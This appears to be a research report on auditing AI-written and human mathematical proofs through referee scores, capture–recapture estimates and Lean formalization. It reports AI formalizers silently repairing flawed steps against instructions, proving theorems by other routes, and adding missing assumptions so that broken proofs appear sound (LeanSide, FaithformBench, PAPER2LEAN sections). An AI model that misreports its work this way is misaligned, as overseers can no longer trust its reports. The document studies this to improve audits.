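The third batch used harder conditions and stronger models. According to First Proof (2026), the ten problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages, and 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9 to grade the anonymized solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra;
- Siege, an Anthropic harness that runs on Claude Opus 5.5;
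- a new version of ProofCouncil;
- MerLean, another academic harness;
- Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3.

After June, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This suits an audit better than the June grades, because "minor revisions" had covered both correct proofs with poor citations and proofs with real errors. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a correctness score from −1 to 1, averaged over two or three referees, with an average of at least 0.5 counting as correct. ProofCouncil got 9 of the 10 problems right, GPT-6 Astra got 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3 and Humanize none, for a total of 23 correct solutions.

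A wrong answer could score lower than no answer, which scored zero. Siege abstained on five problems, and three of its five submissions passed. If such scoring leads models to withhold their weakest proofs, the error rate among accepted proofs could fall even if referees are no better at spotting errors.

The average scores only partly show whether the referees agreed. Four systems received full marks on each of two problems, which is possible only if every referee gave them the top score. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.67 on a geometry problem, so at least one referee gave it less than full marks. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 would produce that average, and so would 1, 0.5 and 0.5, but only the first set would mean that a referee gave the solution no credit. If only two referees read a solution and scored it 1 and 0, it would still count as correct.

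Auditors should therefore record each referee's score as well as the average, and decide in advance whether a proof with a split verdict counts as accepted. First Proof has published the individual reports, so auditors could apply such a rule to the October solutions.

Referees passed some proofs that they thought were badly written. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions passed for correctness, but about a third of the ten received negative average scores for exposition, so at least two of the accepted proofs must have had negative exposition scores.

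### Estimating the errors that both referees missed

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many flawed proofs two referees both missed.

Suppose that two referees read the same set of proofs. The first finds n₁ flawed proofs, the second finds n₂, and m of these appear on both lists. Let N be the unknown total number of flawed proofs. If the referees work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the first referee should have found about the same share of the second referee's list as of all the flawed proofs. In other words, m/n₂ should be about n₁/N, which gives

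N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

The referees have found n₁ + n₂ − m flawed proofs between them. Subtracting this from N leaves an estimate of the number they both missed:

missed by both ≈ (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m

For example, suppose the first referee finds 24 flawed proofs and the second finds 20, with 16 on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. Together the referees have found 28, so they have probably missed about 2.

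The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for every referee to find. Suppose 50 proofs are flawed. In 30 of them, each referee has an 80% chance of finding the error. In the other 20, the error is well hidden and the chance is only 10%.

| | Easier errors | Hidden errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Found by each referee, on average | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Found by both | 19.2 | 0.2 | 19.4 |
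| Missed by both | 1.2 | 16.2 | 17.4 |

The formula gives a total of 26 × 26 / 19.4, or about 35 flawed proofs, which would mean the referees missed about 2. They actually missed about 17. The estimate is too low because both referees find the easier errors, so their lists overlap heavily, and in the formula a large overlap implies that they have found nearly everything.

More generally, suppose that both referees have the same chance of finding any given flaw, and that this chance varies from flaw to flaw with mean μ and variance σ². With a large set of proofs, the formula gives about

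N × μ² / (μ² + σ²)

This equals N only if the variance is zero. Errors that no expert can see don't affect the estimate, since they never appear on either list. Persuasive AI writing could make this bias worse by hiding the same errors from every reader.

Including obviously bad proofs has a similar effect. In the June batch, at least five of the 19 rejected solutions contained a statement that they were incomplete. Any referee would reject these, so they would add to the overlap without showing how well referees find hidden errors. Conversations between referees can also increase the overlap.

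Other problems make the estimate too high. If the editors choose one referee for algebra and another for analysis, each may find errors that the other would miss, and the small overlap will make it look as if many more remain. False alarms, like the one on problem 2, lengthen one referee's list without adding to the overlap. Auditors would have to confirm that each flagged step was wrong before counting it.

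A real estimate for First Proof would require the individual referee reports, because the board's summaries usually merge what the referees found. It would also be unstable, because the number of hidden errors is probably small. If one referee finds three flawed proofs and another finds two, the estimated total is 6 if their lists share one proof and 3 if they share two. If they share none, the formula divides by zero.

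Formalization could replace the second referee. A formalizer has to prove every step in Lean, including the tedious ones that readers skim, so formalizers are less likely to miss an error for the same reason the referees did. The overlap between the errors found by referees and by formalizers would then give a better estimate of what the experts had missed, as long as the formalizers reported every error they repaired.

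### The accepted solutions as a pilot sample

First Proof's organizers did not formalize the solutions that passed grading, so the number of flawed proofs among them is unknown. First Proof has published all 40 accepted solutions from the June and October batches, along with the rejected solutions, the human solutions and the referee reports. Auditors could use the accepted solutions for a pilot.

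Suppose formalization revealed flaws in 2 of the 17 accepted solutions in the June batch. The error rate among accepted proofs would be 2/17, or 12%. If the 22 solutions that did not pass were all flawed, the referees would have missed 2 of 24 flawed proofs, a miss rate of 8%. Excluding the five solutions presented as incomplete would raise the miss rate to 2 of 19, or 11%, which is a fairer measure of how often the referees miss flaws in proofs presented as complete.

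Forty solutions are too few for a precise result. If 7% of such proofs were flawed, a sample of 40 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The solutions also overlap. The 17 from June cover only seven problems, and four of them answer problem 7. Moonshot and ChatGPT gave similar solutions to problem 1, and all three accepted solutions to problem 2 follow the outline of the same published paper. If several solutions share a flawed argument, the auditors will find the same error several times.

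The results would not apply to AI proofs in general. The organizers chose problems that mathematicians had already solved in a few pages, and the referees could compare the AI proofs with known solutions. If the referees still missed errors, experts judging proofs of new theorems might miss more.

The pilot would be most useful for testing the audit's procedure. Auditors could check whether the mathematical errors in proofs that passed were as routine to fix as the referees expected. They could also practice recording repairs. In Moonshot's solution to problem 7, for example, a formalizer would have to define "admissible" and note that the solution had no definition of it.

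The published human solutions would make silent repair especially tempting, because a formalizer who got stuck could copy the missing step from the problem author's solution. Auditors should withhold these solutions and the referees' verdicts until the formalizers have finished, although both are already online.

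## What later checking has found in accepted mathematics

Finding what experts miss requires checking work again after they have approved it. Mathematicians have done this for a number of papers, often with the help of AI. Most of these papers were written by humans, which makes them a useful baseline, because an error rate for AI proofs would be hard to interpret without knowing roughly how often published human proofs are wrong.

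### Fifty theorems from a leading journal

A team led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote the main theorems of 50 *Annals* papers in Lean for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. The team formalized only the statements, so it could find errors in them but not in the proofs.

The journal published 207 papers between 2020 and mid-2026, not counting retractions and corrections. The team rated each paper by how hard its main theorem would be to state with Mathlib's existing definitions, and began with the easiest. The dataset therefore includes 36 of the 40 papers in the easiest category and none of the 74 in the two hardest. It covers 8 of the 13 papers on combinatorics but only 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations.

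Nine of the 50 papers contained slips. The team found two of them in its own review. One author had written "least" where a definition needed "greatest", and another had not said that two sets must be measurable. AI models then audited the files and found that seven more papers lacked an assumption without which the theorem was false. For example:

- A theorem about the Galois groups of random polynomials fails for degree 2, so it needs the condition n ≥ 3.
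- A theorem that proves a conjecture of Marton needs a certain set to be nonempty.
- A theorem about random structures gives an upper bound for a positive probability, and the bound contains the factor log ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm is zero and the bound fails.

These seven papers have several Fields medallists among their authors. The team describes nearly all the slips as trivial. When its own review found a problem, the team asked the authors, who confirmed what they had meant and that the result was still correct.

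By October 2, 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 corrected statements in Lean. Any false corrected statement must be among the other ten. The published proofs could still contain errors if the AI systems used different proofs.

### A missing condition in a statistics paper

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes an AI system that helps authors check their own papers. It reviews each statement in prose, formalizes it in Lean, and asks the author before making any repair that would substantively change a main result. Its developers ran it on three papers of their own.

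| Subject of the paper | Results | Results that needed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 12 | 0 |
| Treatment effects in extreme events | 7 | 5 |
| Neural causal models | 29 | 15 |

The developers had believed these results, which is a weaker test than a referee's approval. They could repair most of the results without changing the main ones much. But two results in the paper on neural causal models were false and beyond repair, though neither was a main result.

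The paper on treatment effects contained a more serious error. It is about how much a treatment changes an outcome when some unobserved noise is extreme. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and researchers see only one of them. One assumption was exogeneity, meaning that among people with the same observed characteristics, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of potential outcomes. Another was that the noise was independent of those characteristics and of who got the treatment.

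The proof then replaced the average of Y(1) among all people at a given noise level with the average among treated people at that level. This is valid only if treated and untreated people are alike at each noise level, but the paper had assumed only that they are alike overall.

The system's AI reviewer found a counterexample. Suppose that a fair coin decides who gets the treatment. Let W be the size of the noise, which is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number w with probability 1/w³. Everyone's outcome without treatment is 0. With treatment, it is

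- Y(1) = W for the people who got the treatment;
- Y(1) = (1 − 1/W³)^(−1/3) for the people who did not.

1/W³ and 1 − 1/W³ are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so Y(1) has the same overall distribution in the two groups, and exogeneity holds. But the order is reversed in the untreated group, so when W is very large, Y(1) is very large for a treated person and close to 1 for an untreated one.

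The paper measures the effect among people whose noise exceeds a threshold t, divides it by t, and lets t grow. For this distribution, the average of W among people with W > t is 3t/2. The treated half therefore contributes an effect of 3/2. The effect in the untreated half stays close to 1, which becomes negligible after division by t. The true average is

½ × 3/2 + ½ × 0 = 3/4

The paper's formula uses only the outcomes of treated people, so it gives 3/2, twice the correct value.

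The authors kept the formula and added the missing assumption that, once both the observed characteristics and the noise are fixed, a person's expected potential outcomes do not depend on who got the treatment. They also added some technical conditions. The AI reviewer found the error while reading the prose, before the system had written any Lean. A formalizer would have got stuck at the same step, because it does not follow from the paper's original assumptions.

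Another mistake concerned how fast the estimates improve with more data. The paper gave an error bound that shrinks like n^(−1/5) for a sample of size n. The reviewer found a case that satisfied the paper's assumptions but where the error shrinks only like n^(−2/15). In that case, the probability that the bound holds tends to zero as the sample grows. The authors had to accept a weaker bound.

### A false theorem in particle physics

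In 2006, Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a paper on the two Higgs doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics. It became a standard reference on when the model is stable, meaning that its potential cannot fall without limit. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) describes adding the paper's results to a Lean library for physics as a "tick-box exercise". Tooby-Smith chose the paper because it was a standard reference and because its mathematical style made an error unlikely. Formalization showed that the paper's main theorem about stability is false, although nothing in the literature had cast doubt on it.

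The potential depends on a size K, which cannot be negative, and a direction k, a vector of length at most 1. It equals

V = K × J₂(k) + K² × J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ are functions of the direction. According to the 2006 paper, the potential is stable exactly when every direction has either J₄ > 0, or J₄ = 0 and J₂ ≥ 0. This condition does guarantee a lowest value in each direction. If J₄ is positive, the K² term eventually outweighs the other, and if J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative, V never drops below zero. But stability requires a single lower limit for all directions together. The lowest value could keep falling from one direction to the next.

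This happens in Tooby-Smith's counterexample, where J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be 0, so J₂ is 0 and the condition holds. Now consider the directions k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) for small positive angles θ. The lowest value of V in such a direction is

−J₂² / 4J₄ = −sin²θ / 4(1 − cos θ)² = −¼ cot²(θ/2)

This is about −25 when θ is 0.2 radians and about −2,500 when θ is 0.02. It falls without limit as θ approaches zero, so the potential is unstable.

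The error probably matters little in practice. It affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler notion of stability that it does not affect. Still, a widely cited theorem was wrong for twenty years, and adding a trivial assumption would not have fixed it. Tooby-Smith proved a correct condition, which is harder to use because it requires one constant that works for every direction.

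Tooby-Smith notes that this was one of the first research-level physics papers anyone tried to formalize, and worries that the literature may contain many such errors. One paper is not enough to tell how many there are, and a formalization that found no error might have attracted less attention. But Tooby-Smith was not looking for an error, so the case is more informative than one that began with a suspicion.

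### Landmark proofs that held up

Formalization has also confirmed famous results. Maryna Viazovska, who received a Fields Medal in 2022, found the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions and then, with colleagues, in 24. According to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, the start-up Math, Inc. used its AI system Gauss to formalize both proofs. It chose the eight-dimensional proof as a test after some mathematicians had started formalizing it by hand. For the 24-dimensional proof, Gauss worked from the paper alone and wrote about 120,000 lines of Lean. The article mentions no errors in either paper, but it says such systems can correct minor errors as they go, so Gauss may have fixed some without flagging them.

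*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports a similar case, except that the formalizers recorded their corrections. MIP\* = RE is a landmark result in quantum complexity theory, and its proof relies on a theorem about a certain test. The published theorem required a parameter k to be at least md, for two other parameters m and d, but a later step of the proof needs k to be at least 400md. The formalizers traced the weaker condition to a typographical error. They also repaired some intermediate error estimates. With the stricter condition, the theorem's conclusion held exactly as printed.

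### Work that AI wrote or helped to write

Kevin Buzzard missed an error in a text he had asked AI models to write. As he explains in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), he needed a theory of finite flat group schemes in Lean for his formalization of Fermat's last theorem. He gave some classic papers to Claude Fable and ChatGPT, had them write an exposition, and read it through. In July 2026 he passed it to the team at Logos, which was developing an AI tool. The next day the team told him that one of the claims was false and gave him an explicit counterexample.

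The models had described a standard construction incorrectly. Buzzard easily fixed the text, and the error did not affect any new theorem. But he had missed the error when he first read the exposition, even though he is an expert in number theory and had spent nine years warning that mathematicians get technical details wrong. He was reading it as background material and might have been more careful as a referee.

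In the same post on Xena, Buzzard also describes a case much closer to what an audit would examine. On May 20, 2026, ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The announcement included statements from mathematicians who had read the proof in advance and believed it. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the whole paper except for one deep theorem of number theory that the proof relies on. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used an AI model to complete a formalization that assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

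In this case, named experts had approved an AI-written prose proof, and formalization confirmed they were right. But this is only one proof, and people formalized it because it was famous.

*LeanMarathon* reports a failed attempt to formalize the same disproof. Much of the number theory was missing from Mathlib, so the system used dummy objects in its place and then got stuck. Auditors would have been wrong to count this failure against the proof.

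The system succeeded with two other papers on Erdős problems. One answers a question of Erdős and Graham about when certain infinite sums are irrational. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved the best-known case on its own, and the paper's five human authors then proved more general theorems, one of which had a real gap in its proof.

One step of the proof has to show that a sequence is large over a whole block of positions. Call n a failure if aₙ is less than eⁿ. The proof takes a position R, lets P be the last failure before R, and concludes that there are no failures from P + 1 to R + 1. But R itself can be a failure. For example, if the failures are 3 and 7 and R is 7, then P is 3, and the proof wrongly concludes that there are no failures from 4 to 8.

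One of *LeanMarathon*'s AI agents found the gap, and another repaired it by changing an earlier lemma, so the theorem still held. *LeanMarathon* does not report that the authors or other experts confirmed the gap, but the reasoning is short enough for a reader to check. Either a human or an AI could have introduced the error, since the general theorem went beyond what Aletheia had proved.

The other paper, on sets in which no number divides another, grew out of a method that GPT-5.4 Pro suggested. In one of its two runs on this paper, *LeanMarathon*'s system recorded six gaps in the source, mostly places where the authors had compressed an argument. One step that they called "a routine calculation" took about 14 lemmas to formalize. Another, which they justified by saying that an induction gives the result, took 22 separate pieces. Both steps were correct, so a recorded gap is not necessarily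 a mistake.

### The eleven OpenAI preprints

OSVerify, a program by Nie and colleagues, found mistakes in all eleven AI-written OpenAI preprints that it examined. It reads prose and does not use Lean. One part searches for possible errors, first in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another part checks whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

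Nie and colleagues call the mistakes nontrivial but do not describe them, identify the preprints or name the experts who confirmed the mistakes. They say each preprint claims to solve a central problem in its field, but they do not explain how they chose the eleven. Auditors would need to know more about the repairs to decide whether any of the eleven proofs was flawed.

The result also doesn't show how often experts miss errors, because Nie and colleagues don't say that any expert had read and approved the preprints beforehand. By contrast, *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error in the principal results of a different OpenAI collection.

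The paper on the Manin constant conjecture provides better evidence that human reviewers missed an error, since they overlooked the same one as the twelve rounds of AI review. OSVerify also found mistakes in papers that leading journals had already published, and the authors revised those papers. Nie and colleagues do not say how many papers they checked to find these mistakes.

OSVerify also misses errors. Nie and colleagues tested it on solutions to First Proof problems, using deliberately weak models and allowing it to reject no more than 5% of the valid solutions. It caught 58% of the invalid ones, or 62% after extra training. They used stronger models for the preprints, so OSVerify may have done better there. A proof that passes the check could still be wrong.

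The errors in OpenAI's October release were also in AI-written work that experts had not yet accepted. The sign error behind the three withdrawals invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Reports differ on who found it. A later Infobae article credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit.

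### Why these figures do not give an error rate

It is tempting to combine these results into a single rate, but the checkers were not counting the same thing.

| Source | What the checkers counted | How they chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* | Published theorem statements | Mostly the easiest to state in Lean | 7 of 50 false without a missing assumption |
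| *PaperFormalizer* | Individual results within papers | The developers' own papers | 20 of 48 needed revision |
| Tooby-Smith | One main theorem | A standard reference | False |
| Nie and colleagues | Whole preprints | Claimed solutions to central problems | 11 of 11 contained mistakes |

The choice of unit alone can change the figure considerably. In the *PaperFormalizer* runs, 42% of the results needed revision, compared with 67% of the papers (two of three). One error can also affect several results. In the paper on treatment effects, the missing exogeneity condition affected the original proposition, a theorem and two lemmas. Similarly, OpenAI's sign error could count as one error or as three bad manuscripts.

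Longer papers also give checkers more chances to find a mistake. If each page had a 2% chance of containing one, independently of the others, about 18% of ten-page papers and 87% of hundred-page papers would contain at least one. Finding mistakes in every preprint could therefore mean that the preprints were written unusually carelessly, or only that they were long and OSVerify was thorough.

The checks also differed in depth. The *Annals* team never examined the proofs, so its figure leaves out the kind of error that *LeanMarathon* found. OSVerify examined proofs but may have missed some errors. Most of the papers were chosen because they were famous, convenient or the checkers' own, which could make the figures too high or too low. Famous proofs, for example, have had more readers, so fewer errors may remain, but they can also be longer and harder.

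*Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) reports that AI agents examined 50 published optimization papers and produced 1,105 possible findings, an average of 22 per paper. One of them is a three-variable example in which a theorem's conclusion becomes 0 ≥ 2. Experts have not yet judged the findings, so no one knows how many are real, and many concern code and experiments instead of proofs.

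Even if experts confirmed the findings, the count would not be an error rate. Udell cites another project in which experts examined 316 AI findings and confirmed 263, or 83%. The 83% is the share of reported errors that were real, not the share of papers that contained errors. It also doesn't measure how many errors the AI missed. In a separate test with 713 planted errors, the best model located only 39%. Udell concludes that estimating how common errors are requires a representative sample and a more exhaustive check, both of which a randomized formalization audit would provide.

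### The kinds of error that readers miss

If an author doesn't say that a set is nonempty or that a sum converges, readers assume it because the theorem would make no sense otherwise. The *Annals* slips show that even excellent authors and demanding referees let such omissions through. These omissions rarely do harm, since a specialist who uses the theorem will usually make the same assumption.

The same habit can hide serious errors. In the paper on treatment effects, the two groups were alike overall but not at each level of noise. In the Higgs paper, the potential had a lowest value in every direction but not across all directions together. Both proofs moved between a statement about the whole and a statement about its parts, and the step looked so natural that it was easy to overlook. The Erdős–Graham proof had a smaller but similar gap, since it covered the positions before and after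 R but not R itself.

Many of these errors were easy to explain once found. The hard part was noticing that a familiar-looking step needed an argument, which Lean would have required. It is less clear how much these cases show about AI proofs in particular. Buzzard's exposition is the only case in which an expert is known to have read a specific false claim by an AI and missed the error, and the human papers contain similar errors.

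The audit's result could depend heavily on how it treats cases that the author never meant to include. Read literally, the definition of a flawed proof covers any proof with a false conclusion, so at least 7 of the 50 *Annals* papers (14%) would count as flawed. If auditors first made the trivial corrections, the rate could be zero. Changing this rule between two model generations could easily affect the measured rate more than any real change in the proofs.

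*PaperFormalizer* has a rule that auditors could adapt. Its AI reviewer calls a result wrong only if it has a counterexample within the paper's intended setting. If every counterexample is a degenerate case that readers would exclude anyway, such as an empty class, the reviewer adds a condition instead. Under this rule, the treatment-effects formula would still count as wrong, but the theorem that needs a nonempty set would not. The theorem about random polynomials is harder to classify, because polynomials of degree 2 are ordinary, even if the author had larger degrees in mind. Auditors could publish the rate both with and without such cases, and apply the same rule to a random sample of human proofs for comparison.

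## How far a Lean result can be trusted as a measurement

Formalization is more thorough than expert reading, but it can still give the wrong answer. The audit's sensitivity is the share of flawed proofs it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound proofs it clears. Silent repair lowers sensitivity, because a formalizer who fixes a broken argument makes it look sound. Specificity drops when the Lean code fails even though the mathematics is right. Misformalization can lower either one, and a bug in the checker could let a false proof through.

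### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what the author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends) attains its maximum. It gives three Lean versions, which in ordinary notation are:

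- If K is compact and nonempty and f is continuous on K, then there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- The same statement without the word "nonempty".
- If K is compact and nonempty and f is continuous on K, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Only the top version is right. Without "nonempty" the theorem is false, because an empty set contains no x. A formalizer who wrote this version would get stuck on a correct proof and might blame its author. The last version is true but trivial, since x can be y itself. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, so a badly flawed proof of the real theorem could pass the audit. In a pilot study for the same paper, 19% of an AI system's formalizations of graduate-level analysis changed the original meaning.

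In *PAPER2LEAN*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize 20 research papers on mathematical optimization. All 20 projects compiled, and none contained `sorry`, the placeholder that Lean allows where a proof is missing. Four experts, two per paper, then compared 494 items, such as definitions and theorems, with the papers. They judged 21 items (4%) unfaithful, across seven papers. That is about as high as the error rate that an audit might be meant to measure.

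One of the 21 had become a tautology. The remark in the paper was that the solutions of a certain system converge in a strong sense if a function has the Kadec–Klee property. The Lean version assumed that the function has this property and concluded the same thing. Its whole proof was `id`, the function that returns its input. An AI checker had compared the statement with the paper and approved it.

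A formalization can also omit parts of the original in ways that are easier to overlook. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI formalization of a textbook. One of the book's theorems covers n × n matrices for any n, but the Lean version consists of seven separate theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7. Some Lean theorems needed assumptions that the book does not make, and some definitions covered only part of the original. In an audit, an error in the proof could lie in the part that the formalizer left out.

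*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, in which contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. At least 83% of these were errors in translating an informal statement that was accurate and explicit. The maintainers catch many errors by running automated provers on the statements. If a prover quickly proves or disproves a supposedly open problem, the formal statement is usually wrong. Auditors could likewise try to refute each statement in their sample, which would expose the missing "nonempty", and look for suspiciously short proofs, which would expose the Kadec–Klee case.

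People still have to do the final comparison, but they have to read only the statements, because the kernel checks the proofs. The statements were a small part of OpenAI's release of August 1, 2026, which contained ten results, most of them on problems that had been open for decades, each with a Lean proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1.

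But these statements were hard to read because they relied on 218 local definitions, which Mathlib's could often have replaced. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, uses its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. If that definition of NP differs from the standard one, the theorem is not about NP. OpenAI's records list the statements as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi infer that no human expert had checked them, though they acknowledge that such a record cannot prove it.

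In one of the ten results, OpenAI's model disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says roughly that certain infinite groups can always be recovered from an algebra built from them. Within a day, a critic objected that the model's groups did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Others found an apparent error in the objection and questioned whether the critic's institution existed. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that a specialist had read the 223-line formal statement and explained what it meant.

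Kallel and El Louadi also report that the statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel check should have settled the objection, at least for the Lean version of the argument. But a reader would still have had to confirm that the statement's other definitions together express what Connes conjectured. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) report in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that a mathematician named Zhou has since published an independent counterexample, so the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof is wrong. But Zhou's counterexample is a single pair of groups, while OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family, which nobody had independently reproduced by September 10.

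To learn whether a written argument works, auditors would have to check that the formal version of each intermediate claim, as well as the final theorem, means what the prose means. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore everything but its statement. The extra checking cancels much of the reduction in work that the ratio of 379 to 1 seems to offer.

### Proving the theorem by another route

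Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. A formalizer who gets stuck on a broken step can therefore prove the theorem some other way, and the finished code will look the same as if the step had been sound.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong et al., 2026) shows how this can happen with a theorem from Euclid's *Elements*. The theorem states that if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then the sides AB and AC are equal. Euclid supposes that AB is longer and cuts off a piece DB equal to AC. Two sides of triangle DBC and the angle between them then equal the corresponding sides and angle of triangle ACB, so the triangles are congruent. But DBC is only part of ACB, which is a contradiction.

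A much shorter proof in Lean lays the triangle on its own mirror image, which immediately gives AB = AC. This proof is valid but uses none of Euclid's steps, so it would have compiled even if Euclid had made a mistake in constructing D.

To prevent this, Mao and colleagues set five conditions for a faithful formal proof:

1. The formalizer divides the whole prose proof into segments and leaves nothing out.
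2. Each segment makes a single claim.
3. The Lean version of each claim, and of the assumptions it rests on, means the same as the prose.
4. The claims come in the same order in Lean as in the prose.
5. Where the prose cites an earlier result for a claim, the Lean proof uses that result before it reaches the claim.

A script can check the division into segments, the order and the citations, but a person or an AI model has to judge the other two conditions. Mao and colleagues built a system called Pistis on these rules and ran it on the first three books of the *Elements*. Pistis marked at least 52 gaps. Of these, 33 were assumptions that automated tools could not derive from what came before, and 2 were wrong citations, including one to a proposition on bisecting an angle where the proof bisects a line. Pistis also refuted an AI-written proof by proving in Lean that an angle described there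 as a right angle is not one.

The five conditions do not rule out silent repair. If the prose derives a true claim from an earlier one by faulty reasoning, the formalizer can keep both claims in the right order and insert a new argument for the second that never uses the first. *ProofFlow* (2025) describes such a case, in which the third step of a prose proof relied on the second, but an AI prover derived the third from the first, even though it had already proved the second. *ProofFlow* avoids such shortcuts by recording which earlier steps each step depends on and letting the prover use only those.

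AI formalizers often make repairs without being asked. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates university students' linear algebra proofs into Lean, one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, that left two matrices with mismatched dimensions. The Lean statement would not compile with the slip in it, so the tool fixed it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

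In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency when they gave eight AI models thousands of deliberately invalidated reasoning steps. One false step concerned a real number x with 3ˣ = 5, but a model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a true theorem. Four small models trained specially for formalization often made such corrections, and the one that handled valid steps best was also the most likely to make them on the harder problem sets. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 made them much less often. Auditors should therefore not choose a formalizer just because it completes the most proofs.

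The rules of a formalization project can also encourage repairs. In the *PAPER2LEAN* system, the agents settle each statement before proving it. If they fail repeatedly and conclude that an assumption is missing, the rules let them add it. This is sensible for someone building a usable library, and acceptable when the paper makes the assumption elsewhere. But the experts found a case where the agents had assumed key facts that the paper's proof was supposed to derive. In an audit, this would hide a gap in the proof by making it look like a harmless condition of the theorem.

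### Wrong prose beside complete Lean code

The Ramanujan Challenge, held in July and August 2026, shows that a prose proof and its Lean version can be only loosely connected. The organizers posed eight number theory problems that they had solved but not published, and two open conjectures. Contestants, nearly all of whom probably used AI, could submit prose, Lean code and other computer calculations together. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports separate expert judgments of the prose and the Lean code for 137 submissions on the eight problems.

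The experts judged 11% of the prose proofs correct when the Lean code contained placeholders or extra axioms, and 49% when it contained neither. They judged only 58% of the code in the second group correct. The rest had other problems, such as definitions that did not match the question, so the 49% figure does not show that valid Lean proofs concealed errors in half of these prose proofs. "Not correct" also covers prose proofs with a gap that was not central.

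However, the figures do imply that at least four submissions combined correct Lean code with a prose proof that was not judged correct. The figures correspond to about 43 submissions, 25 with correct code and 21 with correct prose. The overlap could be smaller than this minimum assumes, so many more submissions may have had correct code without correct prose. Only one expert judged each part, so a few of these verdicts may be wrong.

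An audit would have to require the Lean code to follow the prose proof, which the contest did not. Auditors could work in two stages, as Pistis does. The formalizer first writes every claim of the prose proof in Lean, with placeholders for the proofs, and a reviewer compares these claims with the original. The formalizer then fills in the proofs without changing the claims, proving each claim only from the earlier results that the prose uses for it.

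If that fails, the formalizer may try another way but has to log it. Each entry would give the original sentence, why the formalizer could not follow it, and the replacement. Typical entries would be an added assumption, a changed constant, a new argument for a step, or a claim that the final proof no longer uses. The length of the replacement is also worth recording, because Lean requires many details that any prose proof omits, which is why Mao and colleagues consider perfect faithfulness unattainable. A formalizer who adds three lines of algebra has probably just filled in such details, but one who adds a new lemma with a long proof may have repaired a gap in the argument.

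### Sound proofs that fail in Lean

A strict audit will stop more often at steps that are fine. *LeanSide* marked 11 of 56 fully correct student proofs (20%) as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. Some students had used an unusual strategy that the tool's small library of lemmas did not cover. Others had not stated the dimensions of their matrices, which a human reader would have inferred. The developers chose fast models over strong ones so that students would not have to wait, but an audit could use stronger ones.

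Even with a capable model, it is hard to tell from a Lean error whether the mathematics is wrong. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs that paired each prose step with a Lean version. The models could not run the code. When a step failed in Lean, another model labeled the cause as either a mathematical error or only a formalization problem. The team tested these labels by having Claude Opus 5, which was not shown them, reread samples of the prose.

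Opus judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound in each of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical errors. In each of the four classes that the team attributed to the formalization, Opus judged between 23 and 28 of 30 steps to be sound. The team removed those proofs from its data.

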